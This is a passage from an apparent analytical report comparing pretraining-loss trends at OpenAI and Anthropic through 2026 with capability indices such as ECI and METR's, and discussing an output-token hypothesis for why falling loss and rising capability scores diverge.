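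Even so, each company's later pace can be compared with its own earlier one. From March 2023 to February 2025, the lowest loss happened to fall by about 0.017 a year at both companies. From then until November 2026, it fell by 0.067 a year among OpenAI's released models and by 0.025 among Anthropic's. That is nearly a fourfold speed-up at OpenAI but only 1.4-fold at Anthropic. If AI assistance had made pretraining research much faster across the industry, Anthropic's speed-up should be larger. A backlog specific to OpenAI explains the difference more easily.

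Anthropic's break within 2026 depends mostly on the internal models. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, loss fell by about 0.022 a year, or about 0.031 if Fable 5.2 dates from September. Both rates are close to the 0.026 a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview. From Mythos Preview to the November internal model, the rate is about 0.04. This overstates the speed-up because Anthropic had already shared Mythos Preview with selected organizations, but had not released the November model at all.

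### Why the capability indices broke at a different time

The 2024 speed-up in ECI left almost no mark on OpenAI's loss. Kaplan's data include scores for OpenAI's models on Anthropic's index, which allow a comparison within one company:

| Period | Change in loss | Change in index | Index points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 (May 2024 to April 2025) | −0.002 | +22 | 24 |
| o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra (April 2025 to November 2026) | −0.141 | +27 | 17 |

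OpenAI's models gained capability faster when pretraining loss was flat than when it was falling. Kaplan attributes the gains during the flat period to large-scale reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. Anthropic's models also improved without a change in loss, with the index rising 10.5 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on the index, compared with o3's 149.

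Reinforcement learning explains why capability can rise without a fall in loss, but not why loss could then fall so far without a matching rise in capability. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. At that ratio, the fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have raised the index by about 50 points on its own, almost twice the total gain.

The same fall in training loss does not always come with the same gain in capability score. Fable 5.1 had a loss just 0.002 lower than Fable 5's but scored 4.7 points higher. Anthropic's internal model of August 2026 had a loss 0.010 lower than Fable 5.1's but scored only 1.2 points higher. The internal model may have had less reinforcement learning, but we can't tell from the scores.

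METR reports no break in early 2026 in either ECI or its own METR Capability Index (MCI). Epoch AI likewise describes the ECI frontier as rising in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. These results rule out a speed-up as large as the one in OpenAI's loss. At seven times the usual pace, the ECI frontier would have risen by more than 70 points between February and November 2026, but it rose by about 17. That is still about 1.6 times the usual pace, so a smaller speed-up is possible. The 1.6 estimate depends on a single high score for Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI gained from its lower loss.

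### METR's newer tasks

METR's capability update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, is another check on whether the fall in loss changed what models can do. METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people much longer than those in its earlier collection. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

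In one of the new tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because success is hard to define or slow to confirm. If better pretraining had made up for this, the improvement would probably show in these judgment tasks. The results show no breakthrough, but there are too few earlier scores to tell how fast models are improving at judgment.

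### The output-token hypothesis

On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation for the mismatch in a research note. METR reviews these notes less thoroughly than its reports, and they do not necessarily represent its view. According to Techkoll, the researchers suggest that a model's results depend on how well the base model predicts text and how effectively the finished model uses additional output tokens. The balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models. ECI and MCI let models use output flexibly, so they measure a combination of both, while pretraining loss measures only the first.

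More output helps because a model can work through a problem, find mistakes and try again. When researchers measure loss, the model must predict each token of a fixed text without writing anything first, so chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower the loss.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose a model gets each step of a 100-step task wrong 1% of the time.

| Model | Uncorrected errors per step | Success on the whole task |
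|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 37% |
| Better base model, half as many errors | 0.5% | 61% |
| Original base model, catches 90% of its errors | 0.1% | 90% |
| Both improvements | 0.05% | 95% |

Learning to catch errors raises success from 37% to 90% with the same base model, a change similar to the step from GPT-4o to o3. A better base model then adds only five points. Scores near their ceiling could therefore explain part of the mismatch between training loss and capability indices. But ECI's S-curve is meant to correct for ceilings, so they cannot explain all of it.

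The hypothesis explains 2026 only if gains from using more output slowed at about the time gains from pretraining sped up, and by a similar amount. This could have happened if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning back to pretraining. Otherwise it would be a coincidence. The gains from pretraining may also arrive late, if companies need several months of reinforcement learning to make full use of a new base model. In that case ECI would bend upwards in 2027.

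Some evidence supports the hypothesis. 机器之心 reports OpenAI's finding that, as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. The steady trend Epoch AI found on WeirdML also fits, although that test limits attempts and tools rather than output.

A direct test would be to run old and new models on the same benchmarks with a fixed, fairly small number of output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI's scores under that limit should have risen slowly in 2024 and 2025 and faster from early 2026, as its loss would predict. If they follow ECI instead, there must be another explanation, perhaps that a sample of OpenAI's code poorly represents the rest of what its models do.
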